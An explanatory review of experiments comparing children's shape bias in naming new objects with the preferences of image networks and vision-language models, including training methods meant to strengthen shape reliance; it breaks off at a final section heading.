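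When the objects were still aligned, all the networks chose shape 90% to 100% of the time at the smallest size and 60% to 100% at the largest. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that texture is more noticeable on a larger object because more of it is visible. When the objects were in different places, the scores varied more but stayed above 50% for every network and size.

#### Using new shapes and textures

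The third experiment came closest to the children's test. The researchers combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures to make 256 new objects on a white background. Each object had 15 shape matches and 15 texture matches, and the networks judged all 57,600 triplets.

The preference for shape was weaker than with the familiar objects. When the shapes were aligned, every network preferred shape at the smallest size, but some preferred texture at the largest. Placing the shapes at random lowered most of the scores further. Size had the opposite effect on DINO, which chose shape more often as the objects got larger. The researchers could not explain why.

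A fair test therefore gives no single answer about whether networks prefer shape, because changing an object's size or position could be enough to reverse these networks' choice. A child shown a dax twice as large, or on the other side of the table, would probably still extend the name by shape.

### A preference without any training

The untrained ResNet-50s in the first experiment also chose shape quite consistently. Even networks with random weights respond to shape to some extent. Hermann and Lampinen showed an untrained AlexNet large letters, each made up of small copies of another letter, and trained a simple program to identify the large letter from the network's responses. The program was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

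The untrained networks' preference for shape may have come partly from overlapping pixels, but it persisted when the researchers moved the familiar shapes around. The amount of white in the picture may also have contributed. A knife covers less of the white background than an elephant does, wherever it is placed, so two pictures of knives may produce similar responses even in an untrained network. With the new shapes in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50s scored about 50%, which means no preference, possibly because these shapes differed less in area.

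Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such experiments. When we see two knives, we think of their shape, so we may easily assume that a network matched them by shape too.

A triplet score above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to prefer shape. Comparing the network with an untrained one of the same design is more informative. On the new objects, CLIP and the ResNet-50 and vision transformer trained on ImageNet chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts. This is better evidence of learning than the higher scores in the first experiment, because the objects were new and the untrained ResNet-50s showed no preference when the shapes were in random places.

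### Children and a network learn the same categories

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, gave the same learning task to 24 American children aged five to seven and to ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Over a video call, each child learned six made-up categories, each based on shape, size or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, saying, for example, "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi", and said "Look at these!" for any others. The child then saw 12 new objects and said which ones belonged to the category, as half of them did.

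The pairs also differed in alignment, which is how easy it was to see the defining feature. A well-aligned pair was either a modi and a non-modi that differed only in that feature, or two modis that shared it but had different colours. In poorly aligned pairs, other differences or a shared colour obscured the defining feature. The table gives the average scores for well-aligned pairs.

| Defining feature | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
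|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |

With only one labelled pair, the children found shape easier than size, scoring 79% on shape and 56% on size, while the network did better on size, scoring 60% on shape and 100% on size. Poor alignment did not change this pattern.

#### Two different measures of accuracy

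The percentages for children and the network measure different things. A child's score is the share of the six modis that the child identified, and wrongly calling other objects modis does not lower it. A child who said all 12 objects were modis would score 100%. The network's score is the share of all images it classified correctly, so a network that called every image a modi would score 50% on an equal mix of modis and other objects.

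We can work out the highest score the children could have had on the network's measure. For size, they found 69% of the modis, or about 4.1 out of 6. If they also rejected all six other objects, they were right about 10.1 out of 12, or 85%. The network scored 91%, so it did better on size even if the children made no false choices.

In the shape task, the children found every modi, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how many other objects they also chose. The network scored 53%, so the published averages do not prove that the children did better on shape. They probably did, because they found 69% of the modis in the size task, and children who called almost everything a modi would have found more. Counting the children's wrong choices would show whether they did better.

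Each of the children's averages also comes from only about eight children, because the 24 children had six categories each, spread across 18 combinations of feature, labels and alignment.

#### Was the test species-fair?

Qiu and Leong call their design species-fair, and the children and the network did see the same kinds of pairs. But the network also received a signal indicating whether the two objects in an unlabelled pair belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The network went through its training material 200 times, and the children saw each pair once. The children, however, were almost seven on average and already had years of experience with objects and names.

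Size may also have been easier for the networks to learn than for the children. When every picture has the same dimensions, a network can easily detect that a large object covers more pixels than a small one. The children watched on their own screens and had to work out that size mattered, even though few everyday nouns depend on it.

The experiment also differs from the novel noun test, in which the learner sees a single dax and can generalize by either shape or texture. Here, a well-aligned pair in which only one object is a modi practically reveals the defining feature, so the scores measure how easily each learner picks up a rule about shape when the examples point to it.

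Qiu and Leong recommend comparing how each learner's results change between conditions rather than comparing overall accuracy. The network's score on shape rose from 53% to 80% as it received more labels for well-aligned pairs, but stayed at about 60% with poorly aligned pairs. The children gained little from extra labels overall, and poor alignment did not reliably lower their scores on shape. Comparing changes avoids some of the problems caused by measuring the learners differently, though a child's false choices could still vary between conditions.

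### Does a preference for shape involve names?

A network could choose the shape match in every triplet without having learned anything about names. Researchers ask children about the same objects with and without a name and compare the answers. The triplet test doesn't allow this comparison, because the network receives only pictures. The triplet test is therefore closest to the children's control question, "Which ones are alike?"

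DINO and the head-camera network show that names are not necessary for a high score, since both preferred shape in several conditions without training on labels. Ritter and colleagues did use labels in their test, but Inception's labels only recorded which picture was closer, and swapping them would not have changed the choice. The Matching Network is a better candidate for an effect of naming, because it was trained to name things from one example. Yet its preference for shape was almost the same as that of the Inception network that supplied its representations, so the training in naming does not seem to have increased it.

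Names can still affect what a network treats as similar. Feinman and Lake's small networks came to match new objects by shape or by colour, depending on how their training categories were organised. A network might learn to give shape more weight in all its comparisons, and so store the overhypothesis that things with the same name share a shape. To show that names caused such a change, a researcher would need to train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one with names and one without. Tartaglini and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained with and without labels, and the one trained without labels, using a method called DINO, preferred shape more strongly on the cue-conflict pictures. But DINO's training also included blurred and recoloured pictures, which may have encouraged the network to rely on shape.

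Even a network that had stored the overhypothesis could not distinguish "a dax" from "some dax", because it receives no words.

#### What happens with a second example

A similarity score can partly reproduce the effect of a second example if the researcher averages the representations of the two examples. Suppose sharing a shape adds *s* to the similarity between two objects, and sharing a pattern adds *t*. After the network sees one dajo, the shape match scores *s* and the pattern match scores *t*, so a network with *s* greater than *t* chooses the shape match. If a second dajo has the same pattern but a different shape, the average contains only half of each shape. The original shape match now scores *s*/2 while the pattern match still scores *t*, so the network switches to the pattern match if *t* is greater than *s*/2. The children in Lagarrigue and Thibaut's study made a similar shift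 towards the pattern.

Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalysed choices by 520 adults who had learned new words from pictures. For some words, they saw three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, and for others, three varied examples, such as three different animals. Vera used several networks to measure how far each test picture was from the average of the examples, but this distance does not capture the conclusions people draw from how varied the examples are.

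Adults were less likely to extend a word to pictures that were further from the examples, whether distance was measured with any of the eight trained networks or with an untrained ResNet-50. But they extended the word to only 1.1% of the pictures from the broader category, such as other animals, after three examples like the Dalmatians, and to 77.5% after three varied examples. In the main network Vera used, these pictures were on average almost as far from the varied examples as from the narrow ones (0.845 against 0.892). Measuring the distance to each example separately did not explain the difference either.

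The adults seem to have reasoned as Xu and Tenenbaum's Bayesian theory predicts. If a word covered all animals, it would be an odd coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. The distance between pictures does not reflect how likely the examples would be under each possible meaning.

#### What a network represents and what it uses

A similarity score also cannot show how a network will use the information it represents. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that the later layers of networks trained on ImageNet contain more information about shape than the networks' classifications reveal. Two networks might represent shape equally well and still give different answers because their final layers give shape more or less weight.

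The triplet score is most useful for testing whether training has made a network rely more on shape when it compares pictures. Researchers can measure this with new objects and with networks that have never learned a label, as long as they vary size and position and include an untrained network for comparison. To find out what a name adds, they need a model that takes in words as well as pictures, so they can show it the same objects with and without the name.

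## Vision-language models that are taught a new name

Researchers can copy the children's test most closely with vision-language models, because they can tell a model that an object is a dax and ask which other objects are daxes. They can also change "a dax" to "some dax" and see whether the answer changes.

Unlike a child, a model may have read about the experiment. "Dax" and "blicket" appear in decades of psychology papers, often alongside the finding that children choose by shape. Using new words and objects reduces this problem, but a model might still recognise the kind of question.

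### Shape against colour

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, gave three tasks to Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude. They photographed ten geometric solids, such as cubes and cones, in four colours and from several angles. They described the same objects in text, for example as "a red cube".

In the first task, the model was given three objects of the same shape and colour with one made-up name. It then had to answer whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape, or one that matched only in colour. In the second task, a green cube might be called a dax and a yellow sphere a fep, and the model had to name a yellow cube. In the third task, which used no names, the model had to pick the odd one out from a set where one object had a different shape and another had a different colour.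 A model that picked the object with the different shape was grouping the others by shape.

Overall, the models had a moderate preference for shape over colour, which was usually stronger when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions. In the descriptions, the models gave more weight to whichever feature came first. For example, their answers favoured colour more after "An object that has color red and shape cube" than after the same description with shape first.

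There were several exceptions. In the odd-one-out task, Claude and GPT-4o relied on shape more with text than with pictures, though the reversal was statistically significant only for Claude. When Allen and colleagues varied the word order in the first task, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name to any object that matched in only one feature. Gemini 1.5 behaved differently when the odd-one-out set had only three objects, and the researchers could not explain why.

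The refusals may have been reasonable. When three red cubes share a name, "red cubes" fits the examples as well as "cubes" or "red things" does, and it is narrower. Under Xu and Tenenbaum's theory, that makes it the more likely meaning, as with the three Dalmatians. Children in the novel noun test usually see only one example, so they have much less reason to prefer the narrow meaning.

These tasks do not isolate the effect of a name, because the odd-one-out task, which has no name, also uses a different question and a different number of objects from the other two. A cleaner test would use the same objects with and without the name. The tasks also compared shape only with colour, which had already proved a weak rival to shape for networks trained on ImageNet.

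### Can wording change an inductive bias?

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on the cue-conflict pictures, such as the cat with elephant skin. Given a neutral question and a list of the 16 categories, the models had cue-conflict scores of 53% to 74%, compared with earlier scores of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

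The researchers then asked the models to identify either the shape or the texture. Asking for texture changed the answers more than asking for shape did, because the models already answered neutral questions much as they did when asked for shape. The researchers also had another language model write prompts and improve them using the resulting scores. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective prompts lowered the score to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little effect on how often it recognised one of the two cues. They tested the prompts on the same pictures used to tune them, so the range might be smaller on new pictures.

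Gavrikov and colleagues found that the part of the model that processes the picture passes on information about both shape and texture. In the few models where they could check, the language model then put nearly all its confidence in one of the two answers. The choice between shape and texture therefore seems to happen largely in the language model, which would explain why words can influence it.

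A preference that changes with the prompt can still be an inductive bias. An inductive bias only decides between generalizations that fit the evidence equally well, and an instruction to identify the texture changes which answer is right. A model that complies may have kept the same preference for cases where both answers are equally good. Adults scored only about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape, and their partial compliance is no reason to think that people lack a preference for shape.

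The effect of word order is harder to classify. "Color red and shape cube" describes the same object as "shape cube and color red", so generalizing the name by colour and generalizing it by shape fit both descriptions equally well. By the definition, a tendency to favour the first feature is therefore an inductive bias in its own right. However, Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, since people often mention the most useful property first. If so, the order is part of the evidence, and the bias lies in how the model interprets it.

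Children's preferences also depend on wording, such as whether they hear "a dax" or "some dax". A preference that depends on wording may therefore still be an inductive bias, but we can only measure it for a particular prompt, so a single figure for a model's shape bias means little without the prompt used.

### Where a name stops

Suppose two people agree that shape matters more than colour for deciding what is a dax, but one accepts only toys with exactly the same U-shape, while the other accepts anything with a bend in it. If a researcher makes them choose between a shape match and a colour match, both will pick the shape match, so the test will not reveal that they disagree about where the category ends.

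Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, looked for both kinds of agreement. They used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones such as a chair, 30 hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 objects unlike anything real. They then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 increasingly severe steps, making 19,176 images in all. Some alterations, such as noise, blockier pixels or a change of hue, affected only the image. Others changed the object's texture, deformed its shape, or added or removed parts.

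In the main comparison, a model saw the original with a made-up name, then an altered version. It rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have that name. Thirty adults rated 800 of these pairs on the same scale, with three people rating each pair.

People and models broadly agreed about which alterations mattered. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour or background had little effect. But the models kept applying the name after people had stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, which means they tended to reject the name, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. The models' ratings eventually fell to between 1 and 2 as more parts were removed.

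#### High correlations despite different boundaries

Tür and colleagues measured the agreement with rank correlations, which compare only the order of the ratings. If people rate three pictures 6, 4 and 2, and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though people reject the third picture and the model accepts it. The measure therefore cannot detect when a model applies a name too widely (over-extension).

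Across all 56 combinations of alteration and severity, the correlations with people ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. When the researchers left out one kind of alteration at a time, the range was 0.69 to 0.93. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because any observer who gives lower ratings to more heavily altered pictures will partly match the human order. Within a single kind of alteration, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.99, though each uses only eight average ratings.

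In a second test, the models had to supply the name. The prompt contained the named original, four distracting pictures with captions, and the altered version with a blank to fill in. The table shows how closely each model's ratings matched people's ratings and the model's own use of the name in this test.

| Model | Rank correlation with people's ratings | Rank correlation between the model's ratings and its own naming |
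|---|---|---|
| Idefics-3 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Molmo-2 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings were the closest to people's, but it was the least self-consistent model. It is hard to say which objects it applies a new name to, because that depends on whether it is judging the name or producing it.

People were also more willing to keep the new name for an altered chair than for an altered object they had never seen before. By the last step, their ratings for the two kinds of object differed by about two points, while the models' ratings hardly differed. Tür and colleagues relate this to essentialism, the idea that people think a category has a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance.

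The study has some weaknesses. When Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the more complex alterations by hand, they found that 18 had not worked properly, for instance because an unwanted part had appeared. The comparison group was also made up of adults rather than children. Vera notes that young children call both cats and dogs "doggie", so a model that applies a name too widely by adult standards might be closer to a toddler. Testing toddlers on the same pictures would show whether it is.

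### A habit of agreeing

A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked would also seem to over-extend names. To check this, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, "somewhat disagree", but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, "agree". The adults also saw a few unrelated pairs as an attention check, and all of them answered 1 or 2.

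To estimate how much such a habit might matter, suppose a model judged names exactly as people do but gave a 6 in 30% of cases regardless. Where people's average was 3, the model's would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3, or 3.9. That is close to the lower end of what most models gave but well short of 6. Qwen2-VL's other ratings for unrelated objects were often too high as well, so agreeableness could explain more of its over-extension than this estimate. The researchers ran the check on only one of the five models.

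*VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in related models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families, which favoured "yes" even when the right answer was "no". Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced the tendency, and the models even began to favour "no".

Models don't always lean towards "yes", though. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options such as "valid" and "void", then as a yes/no question. In English, the yes/no format increased the answers equivalent to the second option by between 31% and 203%. Most of the models leaned towards "no" even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The questions were text-only, but the results show that the direction of a yes/no bias can depend on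 the model and the format.

Qwen2-VL gave most of its 6s when the second picture showed one of the objects unlike anything real. A general tendency to agree should have affected its answers about familiar objects just as much. The model may instead have accepted a made-up name for anything that had no name of its own.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show several altered objects and ask which one is least likely to be a dax. A tendency to say yes would not help the model choose. Asking each model about unrelated pairs would also give a baseline for its ratings.

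### What else limits a name

#### Names for other things

Children tend to assume that an object has only one name, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity. This assumption limits which objects they apply a new name to. If a child sees a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and hears "Where is the dax?", the child will usually choose the gadget, because the cup already has a name.

Tür and colleagues found something similar when models had to supply the names. The models used the made-up name least for familiar objects, and GPT-4o mini was especially likely to write "tree frog" instead of the new name. But a model could do this simply because "tree frog" is the most likely caption for the picture. The children's choice of the gadget is better evidence of mutual exclusivity, since they have to use what they know about the cup's name to work out what the new word means.

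Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested this inference directly. They made pictures of rooms containing familiar objects and one of 64 invented ones, and asked models to mark the location of the dax. They counted only trials in which the model had correctly found the familiar objects. If *p*_new is the share of those trials in which it marked the invented object, and *p*_familiar the share in which it marked a familiar one, then the score is

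(*p*_new − *p*_familiar) / (*p*_new + *p*_familiar)

With one familiar object in the room, the six models scored between −0.11 and 0.47, and three scored below zero. With two, they scored between −0.68 and 0.05. Much of that fall comes from having an extra wrong choice. A model that marks one of the objects at random scores 0 when there is one familiar object, but −0.33 when there are two. The average score fell by 0.46, so only about 0.13 of the fall needs another explanation. Even so, most of the models did about as well as guessing or worse.

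The formula also excludes trials in which the model marks nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases when asked for the new object, so its score reflects only a small share of its trials. Thai and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was trained to avoid making things up. All the models did better when the prompt listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list made it explicit that the dax was neither the dog nor the cat, which a child has to work out.

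#### Further examples

Several similar examples can also narrow what people take a name to mean, as they did for the adults who heard one word for three Dalmatians. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models draw the same kind of conclusion from text. They told a model that a program had produced certain numbers and asked whether the program would also produce others.

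If the numbers are 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "even numbers" or "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only seven powers of two. If the program picks numbers at random from those that fit its rule, the probability of any particular sequence of *n* numbers is

P(*d* | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|^*n*

Here |*h*| is how many numbers fit the rule. One example favours "powers of two" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, and three favour it by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. People narrow their guesses accordingly.

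The five models, which included GPT-4o, did not reliably narrow their guesses when they received only the numbers and the question. Missing knowledge about the numbers did not explain this failure. When the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of two, the models began to narrow their guesses, and GPT-4o's came very close to people's. The models could use the examples to narrow a category, but they often needed help considering the possible ways to narrow it.

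Allen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemini 1.5, varying the three objects that shared a name. The model was somewhat more likely to extend the name by shape when the objects had different colours, as a person would be, but the results were inconsistent overall.

Making a model more reluctant to apply names would therefore not be enough. Vera compared two simple artificial learners that accepted the same number of pictures from the category they had learned about, and found that they accepted different ones. A model could likewise apply a name as often as people do and still draw the category's boundary in a different place.

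### Newer models and what they can see

By December 2026, the models in these experiments were several generations old, so we cannot tell from the results whether current models still over-extend names. Improvements in other abilities are only indirect evidence. Some apparent over-extension may be a failure to see that the object was altered. If a model does not detect that a leg is missing, it has no basis for withholding the name, so better perception could help.

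Current models see simple things correctly most of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But over repeated tries, they answered all four questions in a group of closely related ones correctly every time for an average of 85.8% of the groups.

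Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks such as counting and tracking, also found consistent weaknesses in what models can see.

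These errors matter for a test of new names because mistaking a shape or overlooking a missing part can look like an unusual generalization. A researcher could first ask the model what has changed between the two pictures, and count only the trials in which it answers correctly. If the model correctly reports that the dax has lost its legs and still calls it a dax, its boundary for the category differs from people's. Repeating each question would show whether the model answers consistently.

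## Training networks to prefer shape, and what it improves

The tests described so far measure the preference a network develops through ordinary training. Researchers have also tried to strengthen the preference for shape. They hope that a network that recognises a cat despite its elephant-skin texture will also be better at recognising objects in snow, blurred images, sketches and other pictures unlike its training photographs. Training can clearly raise the cue-conflict score, but the benefits are much less consistent. Nearly all of this work uses image classifiers, so it tests how networks sort familiar things rather than how they extend a new name.

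### Repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the cue-conflict test, also made the first training set meant to change networks' results on it. To make this set, Stylized-ImageNet, they used style transfer to repaint the ImageNet photographs in artistic styles unrelated to the labels. Two cats may now have completely different textures, and a cat and a truck may have the same one, so texture no longer helps a network get the label right, but the outline still does.

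Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured a cue-conflict score of 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures, compared with 21% after basic training. Geirhos and colleagues also found that such training made networks better at recognizing some kinds of damaged picture, and suggested that the preference for shape was the reason. But style transfer had produced both the training pictures and the cue-conflict test pictures, so the network was tested on pictures much like those it was trained on.

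### Crops, colour and noise

To find out why ordinary training produces a preference for texture, Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They used images of large letters made up of small ones, and trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large ones from fewer examples, so the convolutional design was evidently not the main obstacle to learning shape.

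Hermann and colleagues then tested the effect of random cropping. Most training programs show the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarged to full size. This adds variety, but a small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When the researchers always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other networks gained between 5 and 9 points. Cropping therefore explains part of the preference for texture, but most of the preference remained without it.

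Altering the look of the photographs had a larger effect. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as the researchers added changes one at a time.

| Training (each row keeps the changes above it) | Cue-conflict score | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
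| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the network did not just get worse at recognising textures. If texture answers had fallen as they did while shape answers stayed at 11.7%, the score would have reached only 33%. The sketches, which have very little texture, are a more independent test. Accuracy on them rose by 8.5 points over the first four changes. The last two changes added 13.5 points to the cue-conflict score but did not improve accuracy on sketches, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by another 2.4 points.

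The labels may also have caused the preference for texture. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, which often differ more in their coats than in their outlines. Hermann and colleagues therefore trained networks on tasks without labels, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated. Some of these tasks weakened the preference for texture and others strengthened it, but every network still gave more texture answers than shape answers. The researchers concluded that people and networks differ here mainly because they see different things, and less because they process them differently.

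Very large networks can also score high without being trained specifically to prefer shape. Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, scored 87%. But more pictures alone are not enough. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs, and it scored 21%, the same as the basic version. ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in design, size and training data, so it is unclear which of these raised its score.

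### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and some aspects of vision keep improving for many years. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising configurations even after surgery, which suggests that early experience matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether starting with similarly poor vision would help a network.

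The researchers collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and wrote a program that changes three things about the training pictures to match a simulated age. The simulated age increases as the network goes through the collection again and again.

The first is sharpness. For a picture *w* pixels wide, the blur has a width of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × *w* / (100 × *x*)

pixels, where *x* is visual acuity written as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away from what a person with normal vision can make out at 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal 20/20 vision gives one of 0.3 pixels, which is hardly noticeable.

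For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the picture with the original, and the original's share grows from zero at birth to 100% in adulthood.

For contrast, the program treats the picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. Broad waves make up the large areas, and narrow ones the fine detail. At a simulated age of *t* months, it deletes every wave whose power is below

T_*t* = P_max × β × (1 − C_*t*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

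Here P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and C_*t* is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose β, which sets how much disappears at birth, and λ, which sets how quickly the threshold falls. If β is 0.0001, one of the values they tried, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power when C_*t* is 0, and deletes nothing when C_*t* is 1.

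#### Scores and accuracy

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and always tested it on sharp, fully coloured pictures. With ordinary training, it scored 34% on the cue-conflict test and classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly. They then trained three versions on the developmental diet. The one that favoured accuracy scored 70% on the cue-conflict test and was 2 points more accurate than the ordinary network. A balanced version scored 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy. The version that put shape first scored 90%, slightly more than the 88% of the youngest children in Huber and colleagues' study.

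These scores are medians over the 16 categories, not shares of all answers, so a gap of a few points between a network and a group of people means little. The general pattern is more reliable, because it also appeared when the researchers trained on ImageNet, and the balanced diet raised the scores of eight other networks, including vision transformers.

The three versions differ partly in how quickly training moves through the simulated months of development. The version that prioritised shape spent one pass through the image collection on each month, while the version that prioritised accuracy covered four months in each pass. Slower simulated development therefore seems to produce a stronger preference for shape, but it leaves less time to learn from the detail in images that simulate adult vision.

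#### Contrast and blur

Earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had relied mostly on blur. Lu and colleagues separated the effects of blur, colour and contrast by training a network on every combination. Blur alone raised the score from 34% to 41%, and blur with colour raised it to 44%. Contrast alone raised it to 73%, compared with the 85% that this network reached with all three. Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference between 41% and 44% could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 41% and 73%.

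Lu and colleagues explain the difference by what each process removes. Blur softens the edges of objects because it removes narrow waves, even strong ones, while keeping broad waves, even faint ones. The contrast threshold removes faint waves of any width and keeps strong ones. In photographs, the strong waves carry most of the overall structure, and the faint ones mostly carry surface pattern.

#### Does the order matter?

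The diet gives the network more varied pictures, as Hermann and colleagues' alterations did, but its order also contributes to the effect. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained another network with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. The network trained in the normal order had a markedly higher cue-conflict score for most of its training.

It is less clear that starting with degraded pictures causes the improvement. A network trained in shuffled order still receives some heavily degraded pictures at the end of training, just before it is tested on sharp ones, while the unshuffled network finishes with sharp pictures. A control that shuffled only the early part of training would separate the effect of starting with degraded pictures from the effect of finishing with sharp ones.

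The balanced network already strongly preferred shape at a simulated age of about 20 months, and Lu and colleagues compare this with the shape bias that Yee and colleagues found in toddlers. The comparison is weak because the toddlers were extending new names, and because Lu and colleagues chose how many months each pass through the pictures would represent.

#### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench is a better test of the diet because its pictures are quite unlike the cue-conflict ones. Each of its 6,874 pictures shows a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village, whose contents together form a shape, such as a cat or a teapot. A network that relies on local detail will name the scene. The table shows how often each network named the hidden shape.

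| Network | Hidden shapes recognised |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 9% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 14% |
| ResNet-50, developmental diet favouring accuracy | 16% |
| Best vision transformer tested | 17% |
| ResNet-50, developmental diet favouring shape | 36% |

The network trained on repainted photographs did only slightly better than the ordinary one, despite its high cue-conflict score. The version of the diet that favoured accuracy did little better. Only the version that put shape first did much better, and it still missed almost two thirds of the shapes. The test may also suit this kind of training unusually well, because people often find such hidden shapes easier to see when they squint, which blurs the picture much as the diet does.

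Lu and colleagues also report that their network beat chatbots such as GPT-4o, which named 15% of the shapes, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which named 21%. The comparison is weak because the prompt told the chatbots to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and didn't mention a hidden shape, so a chatbot that named the scene was following instructions. Both models are also several generations old.

### Learning from edges and from words

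Other methods leave the photographs mostly unchanged and give the network a different teacher. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness at each pixel. Its recordings show outlines more reliably than surface patterns. A teacher network learned to classify such recordings of ImageNet pictures. The student network trained on the ordinary photographs, learning both to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's probabilities for the same picture, a technique called knowledge distillation.

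The student's cue-conflict score rose from 21% to 37.5%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. But its internal representations were more useful for other tasks. When the researchers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for each of 19 tasks, its average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the basic network's.

Another student learned from a teacher that had seen only edges drawn by a computer program. It classified 27.9% of sketches correctly, almost the same as the event-camera student's 28.1% and well above the basic network's 23.7%. Yet its cue-conflict score was only 27%. Two networks can therefore recognise sketches almost equally well and still differ by 10 points on the score meant to measure their preference for shape.

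Language can act as a teacher too. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, gave a language model a written description of each category and used its representations of these descriptions to guide an image network. As well as learning the labels, the network had to reduce

L = (1/N²) × ‖S_v − S_l‖²

where N is the number of pictures in a batch, S_v is a table of how similar the network finds each pair of pictures, and S_l is a table of how similar the language model finds the descriptions of their categories. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and trucks, the pictures should be too.

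The network shifted towards shape answers on cue-conflict pictures, even though this method does not make texture less informative. Its accuracy also rose from 58.7% to 65.6% on ordinary test photographs, and from 10.6% to 15.0% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A stronger preference for shape therefore does not always reduce accuracy. However, these networks learned from a small collection of low-resolution pictures, and 15% is still poor, so it is uncertain how much a larger network would gain.

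### Does a preference for shape improve generalization?

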